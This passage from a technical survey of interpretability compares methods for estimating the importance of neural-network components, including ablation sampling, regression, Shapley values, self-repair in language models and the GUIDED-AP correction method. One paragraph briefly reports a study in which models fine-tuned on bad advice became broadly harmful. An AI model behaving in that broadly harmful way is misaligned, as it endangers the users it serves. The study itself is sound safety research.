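The choice also depends on the number of prompt pairs, D. A group search has to patch every group on every pair, so its compute grows in proportion to D, while subsampling can use a different pair for each run. When the gradient may be unreliable, as with whole layers, and there are too many components to enumerate, Kramár and colleagues suggest Blocks for a single pair, partly because its results are easy to understand, and subsampling for many pairs.

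### Fitting all the effects together

Subsampling treats the effects of the other components as noise, even though the researcher knows which components each run patched. Linear regression uses this information by finding the set of effects that best fit all the runs. In the four-run example, it could account for A being absent whenever C was present.

Learning every separate effect by regression takes at least N + 1 runs, even if the effects add up perfectly, because there are N unknown effects and one unknown baseline. Enumeration takes about as many, so regression alone doesn't reduce the total.

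Shah and colleagues use regression for a different purpose. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), is meant to predict what happens when many components are ablated at once. For each input, such as one image, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the components.
2. Set the weights of those components to zero, run the model and record the metric.
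3. Repeat this m times.
4. Use least squares to fit the formula: predicted metric = b + the sum of w(n) over the components left intact.

The coefficient w(n) estimates the contribution of component n. The metric is a margin, the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

Shah and colleagues ran their main experiments on three image classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNets) and a vision transformer (ViT), using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are standard collections of labelled images. They also tested two language models, GPT-2 on short stories and Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

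| Model and data | Components | Share ablated in each run | Runs per input | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 3.1 |
| Phi-2, questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 1.8 |

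In every case, COAR used more runs than it would have taken to ablate each component once. To test whether the extra runs were worthwhile, Shah and colleagues ablated new random subsets and compared the results with COAR's predictions. With 5% of ResNet-50's filters ablated, the average correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65. Adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of 0.34.

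The figure of 0.34 is low because 5% of the filters is 1,136 filters, and the effect of ablating that many together is far from the sum of their separate effects. Sampling error is not the cause, because the single effects were measured directly. COAR does better because it is fitted to runs with a similar number of filters ablated, but its correlation of 0.65 still accounts for only about 42% of the variation.

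COAR's predictions were still better than those from single ablations when it used fewer runs. On ImageNet it used a fifth as many, or 20,000, which is slightly fewer than the number of filters. On CIFAR-10 it used a tenth as many, or 5,000, though this is still about twice the number of filters.

The language-model results varied more between models than between the shares of components ablated:

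| Share of components ablated in the test | GPT-2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |

These are average correlations over 1,000 stories and 500 questions. They show that a linear formula can predict joint ablations fairly well. Shah and colleagues do not report how well single ablations would have done on these models, so it is unclear how much the regression contributed.

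The coefficients also depend on the share of components ablated. Shah and colleagues fitted coefficients for ResNet-50 twice, once with 5% of components ablated and once with 10%. The 5% fit predicted small ablations better, and the 10% fit predicted large ones better. If effects were additive, both fits would converge to the same coefficients. A COAR coefficient is therefore a poor substitute for I(n), though it can be a better guide for removing several components together. For example, Shah and colleagues used the coefficients to choose eight ResNet-50 filters whose removal cut accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

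### Using fewer runs than components

If only a few of the N components matter, finding them can take far fewer than N runs. Compressed sensing, a branch of statistics and signal processing, studies this kind of problem. If k of the N effects are nonzero and the effects are additive, the number of measurements needed is roughly proportional to k × log(N/k). For ten components out of a million, this expression is about 115, which must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the method and the noise.

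The usual tool is the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero and keeps only those that improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* applies the Lasso to attention heads. Each measurement sets a random 1% to 5% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero and scores the model on a task. For school mathematics, one measurement covers 100 questions, so it takes far more than one forward pass.

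With 2% of the heads ablated in each of 100 measurements, each head is ablated twice on average. If the heads are chosen purely at random, about 13% are never ablated. The study therefore also tried stratified sampling, which ablates every head about equally often and usually worked better. The next table compares stratified sampling with ablating heads one at a time. It shows how far the score fell when the five heads each method ranked highest were removed.

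| Task | Fall with heads chosen one at a time (1,024 measurements) | Fall with heads chosen by stratified sampling | Measurements for stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 47.9 | 48.4 | 100 |
| Python programming | 17.0 | 16.0 | 200 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 85.4 | 200 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 34.5 | 100 |

On these figures, random subsets do about as well as single ablations with a tenth to a fifth of the measurements. The true saving is probably smaller. The 48.4 for mathematics came from a good draw, and repeated draws averaged 40.6. The measurement counts also leave out the search for good settings. The study recommends trying 100, 200 and 300 measurements with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads ablated, and keeping the combination that finds the most damaging heads. Running all nine combinations separately would take 1,800 measurements, more than the 1,024 needed to ablate every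 head once. The method saves compute only if a researcher can reuse settings from an earlier task or model.

The method is also much less accurate as a way of ranking single effects. The study checked how many of the heads with the largest single effects on mathematics it recovered:

| Measurements | Share of top 2 found | Share of top 5 found | Share of top 10 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
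| 200 | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| 300 | 67% | 53% | 27% |

According to the study, the figures are low because most heads on the list have small effects. Two heads account for most of the damage, and removing just those two lowers the score by about 35 points. The ranking of the others is mostly noise, as the standard error formula predicts. But small effects don't explain why 100 measurements found only one of the top two heads on average.

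Some heads also violate the additivity assumption. Removing either of two heads in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowers the average mathematics score by 81 points. A score cannot fall below zero, so a measurement that ablates one of these heads gives almost no information about any other head. With 5% of heads ablated, about one measurement in ten would include at least one of the two. The study calls them universal heads because they affect many tasks, and it removes them from its lists of task-specific heads.

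### Adding interactions to the fit

A linear fit treats interactions as noise, but the same random runs can be used to estimate them. This is difficult because there are so many possible interactions. *SPEX* (2025) introduced a method for finding the important interactions among the words or sentences of a prompt without listing every combination. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 words or sentences, and they reduce this about tenfold.

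Their method fits gradient-boosted trees to the results from random subsets. A decision tree predicts the metric through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether head A is present and, if it is not, whether head B is. The presence of B can then affect the prediction only when A is missing, so the tree represents an interaction between them. Boosting sums many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The researcher then converts the trees into a list of separate effects and interactions and keeps the largest.

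Trees work well here because they tend to find an interaction between three components through the effects of one or two of them. This fails if the three components matter only in combination. Butler and colleagues tested for this on a text task and an image-captioning task by taking the strongest interactions and removing one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations were also among the strongest. They tested words and parts of images, so the result may not hold as well for attention heads.

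They applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on US history. They took the 96 heads of three neighbouring layers at a time and tested 5,000 random subsets, each removing about half of the heads. At 1.7 seconds per subset, this took about two and a half hours on one GPU. The method saves no computation over exact measurement of heads and pairs, since 96 heads form 4,560 pairs and 5,000 ablations would have been enough to test every head and every pair separately. However, the aim was to find out what happens when half the heads are missing, which measurements of pairs would not show.

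Butler and colleagues used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep, then tested the reduced model on questions not used for fitting. In early, middle and late layers, keeping the heads chosen with the trees gave higher accuracy than keeping those chosen with the Lasso. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the fitted effects in deeper layers.

Part of that interaction may come from the procedure. After removing heads from a layer, Butler and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the rest to compensate, so each head's contribution depended on how many others in its layer remained. They did this in all the layers they tested, so the scaling alone does not explain why interactions grew with depth.

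Whether interactions are worth fitting depends on how many components the researcher wants to remove. The compressed sensing study used 300 measurements of all 1,024 heads to find five mathematics heads, and removing them lowered the score by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX, with 500 measurements, found five heads whose removal lowered it by 41.9. The comparison was uneven. ProxySPEX had a tenth of the measurements that Butler and colleagues used, but it searched only 96 heads, in layers that included the two most important ones. Still, the linear fit was enough to find a handful of heads whose removal was damaging, while the trees' advantage appeared when Butler and colleagues removed many heads at once.

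## Redundant components and Shapley values

When components interact by backing each other up, it is unclear which quantity should count as a component's importance, which is a deeper problem than error in an estimate.

As an example, two hypothetical behaviours each depend on components A and B. The metric is 1 when the behaviour works and 0 when it fails. To avoid minus signs, this section measures effects as falls in the metric, −I(n), so a positive number means that removing the component harms the behaviour.

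| Removed | Fall if either component is enough | Fall if the behaviour needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating them one at a time gives each a score of 0, even though ablating both removes the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both components, each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the effect of ablating both together.

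The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, handles both cases. A component's Shapley value is the average fall in the metric when it is removed, taken over all possible orders of removing the components one at a time. If either A or B is enough for the behaviour, the metric falls only when the second of them is removed, but if the behaviour needs both, the whole fall comes when the first is removed. Each is removed first in half the orders, so A and B both have a value of 1/2 in both cases.

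The Shapley value therefore gives redundant components credit, but it cannot show whether the behaviour would continue if one of them were removed. A and B are interchangeable, so any measure that gives interchangeable components equal values, and whose values add up to the total fall of 1, must assign 1/2 to each, whether the behaviour needs both components or only one. The interaction between A and B distinguishes these cases because it is +1 when either component is enough and −1 when the behaviour needs both.

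### Averages over different amounts of damage

Single effects and Shapley values belong to one family. Suppose a researcher removes each of the other components with probability p, independently, and then measures the extra fall from removing n as well. Let S be the random set of other components already removed. The average extra fall is

E_p(n) = average over S of [fall with S and n removed − fall with S removed]

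If either component alone is enough for the behaviour, removing A matters only when B has already been removed, so E_p(A) = p. If the behaviour needs both, removing A matters only when B is still there, so E_p(A) = 1 − p.

| Quantity | Value of p | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single effect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subsampling | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
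| Shapley value | all values equally | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Denoising effect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, gives every subset of the other components the same weight. At p = 1 every other component is missing, so E_p(n) is how much restoring n alone would raise the metric. Restoring n in this way is denoising when the replacements are corrupted activations.

To see why the Shapley value is the average over all p, give each component a random number between 0 and 1 and remove the components in increasing order of their numbers. All orders are then equally likely. If n's number is p, each other component has gone before it with probability p, and n's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The algebra agrees. A particular set of s other components, out of N − 1, has probability pˢ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ˢ, and the integral of this from 0 to 1 is

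s! (N − 1 − s)! / N!

This is the weight of that set in Shapley's formula. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) use the same integral in their proof that the Shapley value is the only measure with the properties they want.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal for two components but can differ greatly for more. If any one of ten components is enough, E_p is p⁹. Each component then has a Shapley value of 0.1 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/512, and the ten Banzhaf values add up to about 0.02 instead of 1.

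Each sampling scheme in the previous section therefore estimates a different quantity. Subsampling with p = 0.01 stays close to the single effects in these small examples. COAR's coefficients roughly estimate E_p, with p set by the share of components ablated, and ProxySPEX's random subsets, which remove about half the heads under study, correspond to the Banzhaf value. More runs bring an estimate closer to its own quantity but not to the others. If a component's estimate grows as p rises, other components can probably compensate for its removal when they are present. If the estimate shrinks, the component probably depends on others that are now ablated.

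### How much language models compensate

Evidence of compensation usually comes from comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit when all later components are held at their normal activations. The total effect, which I(n) measures, lets the later components respond. Removing a component should also disrupt whatever depends on it, so one would expect the total effect to be larger.

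McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most prompts and layers. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of an attention layer that contributed strongly to the answer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which had been an earlier explanation for why models can cope with missing parts.

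Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but its strength varied erratically, even for the same head. It could be negligible on one token and so strong on another that the model did better without the head.

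Part of this repair involves no backup at all. The model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after, and nothing else downstream responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most, or keeping the divisor fixed.

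Later measurements confirm that rescaling explains only part of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL and found 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs contributing more to the answer. The rest came from rescaling and from heads that suppressed copied words less than they normally do. Storing the model's weights at lower precision, which damages heads without removing them, also led to some repair.

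### Backups and counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that compensate for an ablated one were already counteracting it before the ablation, rather than switching on afterwards as the word "repair" suggests. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the activations of these neurons in steps, from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement. At each step, they measured how much 81 downstream directions (neurons, or combinations of them) contributed to the verdict.

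Of the 81 directions, 68 had a clear slope as the signal weakened, and straight lines fitted to three steps predicted two further steps with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup component would give a bent curve, because it should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone and then switch on. Of the 68 directions, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the main neurons and did so less as the signal weakened.

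This is good evidence that much compensation is a steady opposing force, at least on this task. But the directions came from a list chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different among components in general. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the pattern.

Layers often partly cancel each other's output even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 exactly opposite). The correction also grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output, so a smaller output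 would be corrected less. But GPT-2, the model with the best-documented backup heads, lacks this pattern, so correction by the next layer can't account for all self-repair.

How to read a small effect depends on whether the other component is a backup or a counterweight. Suppose component P adds 1 to the metric and N responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing P also removes N's response, so the metric falls by only 0.3, which is P's net contribution. The Shapley values are 0.65 for P and −0.35 for N. P gets more than twice its single effect because half of the orders remove N first, and removing P then lowers the metric by the full 1. Removing only the other component distinguishes the two cases, since the metric stays the same if that component is an idle backup and rises if it is a counterweight.

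### Removing the main components first

The name task in GPT-2 small is the standard example of backups. Three name mover heads copy the right name to the output, yet removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

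The study finds backup heads by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again with the main heads removed, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. When A is removed, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 in the example where either component is enough, and shrinks from 1 to 0 in the example where both are needed. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, including those that involve several of them at once, so there is no need to measure each combination separately.

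This ranking scored 0.941 at finding the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by their single effects under the same zero ablation had scored 0.603. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage that does. A version that also compared the model with and without the main heads, but used gradients instead of exact effects, scored 0.938. Two rankings that used only the damaged model scored 0.758 and 0.767. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the damaged model with the intact one, and using exact effects instead of gradients adds little.

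The method works only if someone has already identified the main heads. ProxySPEX does not require this, but its subsets remove so many heads that the interactions it finds may differ from those in a nearly intact model.

### Estimating Shapley values from random orders

An exact Shapley value requires a run for every subset of components. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, tried to compute exact values on a small image dataset and had finished 30% of the calculation after a week on four GPUs. Researchers therefore sample:

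1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Remove them one at a time in that order, running the model after each removal.
3. Credit each component with the fall in the metric when it went.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each component's credits.

One order takes about N runs and gives each component one credit. A component's average credit is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, however the components interact. After m orders, the standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the credits divided by √m. In either of the two cases, component A's credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 100 orders take about 14,400 runs per prompt, about 100 times as many as testing each head once.

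Ghorbani and Zou introduced two ways to reduce the number of runs. The first, truncation, stops partway through an order. Once so many components are missing that the network has stopped working, removing more can hardly change the metric, so the method gives the remaining components zero credit without running the model.

The other is a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of a gambler who has to decide which slot machines to keep playing. If the aim is to find the top 100 components, there is no point in refining the value of one that is clearly in or clearly out. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each component and goes on sampling only those whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value. When no such components remain, it stops. Ghorbani and Zou compute the intervals from the empirical Bernstein bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error after t credits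 is at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) × variance / t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

where R is the range of possible credits. The first term is small for a component whose credits barely vary, as most don't. The second term shrinks faster with t but does not depend on the variance. With their settings of δ = 0.05 and R = 1, it takes about 86,000 credits to bring that term alone down to their tolerance of 0.0001.

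In a test on SqueezeNet, an image classifier, ordinary sampling needed on the order of 100,000 credits per component, as the bound suggests. The bandit algorithm needed 8.7% as many on average, and its ranking correlated at 0.988 with the one from ordinary sampling. The intervals were thus much wider than the actual errors. Truncation reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

### What researchers have found with them

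Ghorbani and Zou's main experiment covered the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. They replaced removed filters with their mean outputs and used accuracy on random batches of 128 images as the metric. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

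The calculation used about 3,000 removal orders and stopped most of them before removing 1,500 filters. That comes to at most about 4.5 million batch evaluations, though the paper gives a figure ten times higher. Even 4.5 million is about 260 times the number needed to remove each filter once. The calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Negative Shapley values can also help identify components that reduce accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to classify faces by gender, and the model was right for only 54.7% of black women in a test set balanced by race and gender. Removing the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on black women's faces raised this to 81.9% without retraining.

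Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the method to attention heads. They took XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 heads, trained it further on English examples of a task, and looked for heads that hurt performance on the same task in other languages. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the four to nine heads with clearly negative Shapley values raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 percentage points across 15 languages.

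The largest gain came from labelling parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3% on average, so choosing heads by Shapley value accounts for only part of the gain. Calculating the Shapley values took about 98 times as much compute as a gradient method, which did worse in both tasks. The gradient method ignores the sign of an effect, so it could not have separated harmful heads from helpful ones. Ablating one head at a time would have been a better comparison because it measures the sign.

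Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same procedure to test whether related points of grammar depend on the same heads. They computed values for the 144 heads in each of BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million) on 67 English constructions, and grouped constructions with similar values. Six of the ten groups were largely the same in both models. In BERT, they then removed the ten most valuable heads for one construction and measured accuracy on the other constructions. In three of those six groups, accuracy fell significantly more for constructions in the same group than for those outside it. They acknowledge the usual drawback of zero ablation, which is that it may do damage beyond removing a head's contribution.

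Vahedifar and colleagues applied Shapley values to a network that learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. After each task, their method freezes the filters with the highest values and leaves the rest trainable. With ResNet-18 and ImageNet divided into ten tasks, it reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for the best competing method that stores no old examples, and took 1.24 times as much compute. The paper reports 39.4% in another table for what appears to be the same experiment, which would reduce the advantage to one percentage point. The methods differ in more than their measure of importance, so the result does not show that choosing filters by their single effects would have worked less well.

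Only Ghorbani and Zou's study compares Shapley values with the effects of removing components one at a time. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of four kinds of object more than removing the filters with the largest individual effects. This favours Shapley values as a guide to removing many components together, but does not test how well they estimate the effect of removing just one.

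### Which quantity to call importance

Of the axioms that supporters of the Shapley value cite, the one that singles it out is that all the values add up to the total effect. The other three are that a component that never changes the metric gets zero, interchangeable components get equal values, and the values for a sum of two metrics are the sums of the values for each. These three are sensible, but E_p meets them at every p, including p = 0, so they give no reason to prefer Shapley values to single effects. Dividing credit or blame requires values that add up to the total effect, but predicting the result of an intervention does not. That requirement also makes the two-component cases look the same.

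The stronger argument is about redundancy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, note that if two components play an identical and critical role and one is enough, removing either alone has no effect. Both score zero, and a researcher who relied on these scores would discard both. They also prove that, outside special cases, single effects (the effects of removing one component from the intact model) cannot be Shapley values for any metric. Their proof separates out the single effect's part of the Shapley value, which has a weight of 1/N because each of the N components is removed first in 1/N of the possible orders. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that weight is 0.7%, and the other 99.3% goes to the effects of removing a head after other heads have already been removed.

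Many of those models are too badly damaged for their behaviour to be good evidence about the original. On average, half of the other components are missing when a component's turn comes, but Inception-v3 stops working after losing about 10% of its filters at random. This fragility also weakens the argument about redundancy. Suppose a network works only while at most 10% of its filters are missing, and it also depends on a pair of filters. A filter in the pair then gets credit only if it is removed in the first tenth of an order. If either filter is enough, its Shapley value is the integral of p from 0 to 0.1, which is 0.005, where p is the fraction of filters already removed. If the network needs both, the value is the integral of 1 − p over the same range, which is 0.095. The redundant filter gets a nineteenth as much credit as the necessary one, so in a fragile network the Shapley value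 mostly loses its advantage of giving credit to redundant components.

Held and Yang reduced the problem by counting a head's credit only while at least half of the heads remained, so their estimates are close to an average of E_p for p between 0 and 1/2. With two components, that average is 1/4 for each if either is enough and 3/4 if both are needed. Their method gives redundant heads some credit and distinguishes the two cases, but the values no longer add up to the total effect, so they are not Shapley values.

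A single effect, by contrast, describes one intervention on an otherwise intact model, and anyone can check it with one patched run per prompt pair. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair seldom hides an important component completely, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that one of them usually still stands out after losing 70% of its apparent effect. This is a good defence of single effects where repair is partial, as it usually was in their experiments. It fails for the name movers, whose backups hide almost all of the damage.

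Single effects are therefore the better starting point for finding the components behind a behaviour, provided that the researcher then removes the highest-ranked ones and measures the rest again. For 144 heads, the two sweeps take fewer than 300 runs per prompt, compared with 14,400 for estimating Shapley values from 100 random orders. The second sweep can reveal backups to any component found in the first. It doesn't help when two components compensate for each other so completely that neither stands out in the first sweep, because the researcher then has no reason to remove either. Finding such a pair requires removing components together, which takes many more runs.

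## Exact measurement of a chosen few

Sweeping every component twice is practical for 144 heads but not for millions of neurons. When there are too many components, researchers usually rank them with a fast estimate, such as attribution patching, and verify only the top B, as Kramár and colleagues propose. Verification adds B runs per prompt pair to the few that the ranking takes.

Components can also be ranked without gradients. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice. It ranked sparse features by how much the fine-tuning had changed their activations and picked the 1,000 whose activations had fallen most. It then boosted each one in turn to see whether the model would behave well again.

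Verification removes false positives but not false negatives, because components below the cut-off are never measured exactly. A researcher who verified the top 20 heads on the name task would miss the head that Zhang and Wang found at rank 27 instead of 7, and the 20 measurements would not reveal the omission.

Verification also corrects only the estimates it replaces. If a researcher measures 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer, the estimates for the other 98% are still wrong by as much as before. This hardly matters for a short list of important neurons, but it matters more for finding out how an effect is spread across the layer, because thousands of small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one.

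### Using measured errors to correct the rest

An exact measurement reveals the error of an estimate as well as the true effect:

error = exact effect − estimated effect

If the estimates for different components have similar errors, a few measured errors can be used to correct many other estimates. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors were often similar. In about half of the layer-prompt combinations they tested in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign. Wulff and Cangelosi saw a related pattern in the robot model π0.5, where attribution patching increasingly underestimated effects in later layers, leaving aside changes of direction.

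GUIDED-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses this regularity. With a budget of 256 measurements for one layer and one prompt pair, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of their estimates and divide the list into eight equal groups.
3. Pick eight neurons at random from each group and measure the exact effects of these 64.
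4. Calculate the 64 errors and take their median.
5. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, skipping any that are already in the sample.
6. Use the exact effects for the 256 measured neurons, and add the median error to the estimate of every other neuron.

Dividing the list into groups gives a stratified sample, which always includes neurons with large, medium and small estimates, but a plain random sample worked about as well in Gemma-2-9B. Using the median mattered more. It is the single correction that minimises the total absolute error in the sample, and a few very large errors barely change it. On subject–verb agreement, correcting by the median lowered the error by 19.2% compared with verification alone, while correcting by the mean lowered it by 10.4%.

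### An example with eight components

Suppose a layer has eight components and the researcher can afford four exact measurements. The numbers are invented.

| Component | Estimate | Exact effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | +0.30 |
| 2 | −1.20 | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| 6 | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
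| 8 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Verification alone measures components 1 to 4. The errors of the other four remain, and their absolute sizes add up to 0.34.

GUIDED-AP might instead sample one component from each half of the list, say 3 and 6. Their errors are 0.10 and 0.08, so the median is 0.09. It uses the other two measurements on components 1 and 2. Adding 0.09 to the estimates for 4, 5, 7 and 8 leaves errors of 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.13, which total 0.23, about a third less than with verification alone.

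A sample of two is risky, though. If it had consisted of components 1 and 5, the median would have been 0.21 and the total error 0.55, which is worse than with no correction.

Adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate also does little to reduce false negatives. If a component had an estimate of 0.05 and an exact effect of 2, the correction would raise the estimate only to 0.14. GUIDED-AP would find such a component only if it were in the sample, and a neuron in a layer of 14,336 has a 1 in 224 chance of being sampled. The method therefore improves the estimated sizes of effects more than it improves the list of important components. In the tests on Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP and verification alone each found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

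### When the sample is worth its cost

Every measurement in the sample is one fewer for verification. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues describes the trade-off. Compared with verification alone on the same budget, GUIDED-AP lowers the total absolute error by

H − E − C

- H is the reduction that the best possible single correction would achieve for the unmeasured estimates.
- E is the part of H that is lost because the sample's median is not exactly the best correction.
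- C is the extra error that verification alone would have removed by measuring more of the components with large estimates.

In the example, the errors of the unmeasured components 4, 5, 7 and 8 total 0.41. The best correction, 0.11, would reduce this total to 0.21, so H is 0.20. The sample's median reduces it to 0.23, so E is 0.02. Verification alone measures component 4, whose error is 0.15, instead of component 6, whose error is 0.08, so C is 0.07. The net gain is 0.11, because the total error is 0.34 with verification alone and 0.23 with the median correction.

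This part of the theorem is arithmetic and holds for any set of errors. The other part limits E. For a sample of n components and any t below one half, the probability that the sample's median falls outside the middle fraction 2t of all the errors is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With n = 64, the median has at least a 95% chance of lying between the 33rd and 67th percentiles. The bound does not depend on the number of components in the layer, so a sample of 64 gives the same guarantee for a layer of 25,600 neurons as for one of 14,336.

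The sample is therefore worthwhile when most errors share a sign and are similar in value, and when the verifications it replaces would have removed little error. If positive and negative errors are equally common, the best correction is close to zero and the sample wastes measurements. On subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B, the correction removed about 20% of the error that verification alone left, while the replaced verifications would have removed only 1.4%. A larger sample replaces more verifications, and on the name task, increasing the sample from 64 to 128 reduced the overall gain from 18.0% to 15.8%.

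### Results on single prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDED-AP on three layers of each of three models, using 256 measurements per layer. They compared it with verification alone, giving both methods the same running time. The table shows how much GUIDED-AP reduced the mean absolute error.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Name task | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
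| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

In Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP had the lower error on at least 96 of 100 prompts for each task. The evidence for Qwen3-32B is weaker because it covers only 10 prompts for the name task, 31 for factual completion and 40 for agreement.

However, the errors were already small. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, the total error of attribution patching was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect. Verification lowered this to between 0.9% and 1.7%, and GUIDED-AP to between 0.7% and 1.2%.

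Rounding matters when errors are this small. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the last step of the reference effects at higher precision, the gains in Gemma-2-9B fell to 10.1%, 23.4% and 15.4%. The gains rose again to 16.3%, 25.4% and 20.4% when they also measured the chosen neurons at higher precision. This is probably because every exact effect subtracts the same clean metric, so a rounding error in that metric shifts the whole sample.

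Zhang and colleagues also asked how long each method takes to bring the error in Gemma-2-9B down to 1% of the total effect.

| Task | Error with GUIDED-AP | Seconds per layer | Measurements for verification alone to reach 1% | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
| Factual completion | 1.20% | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
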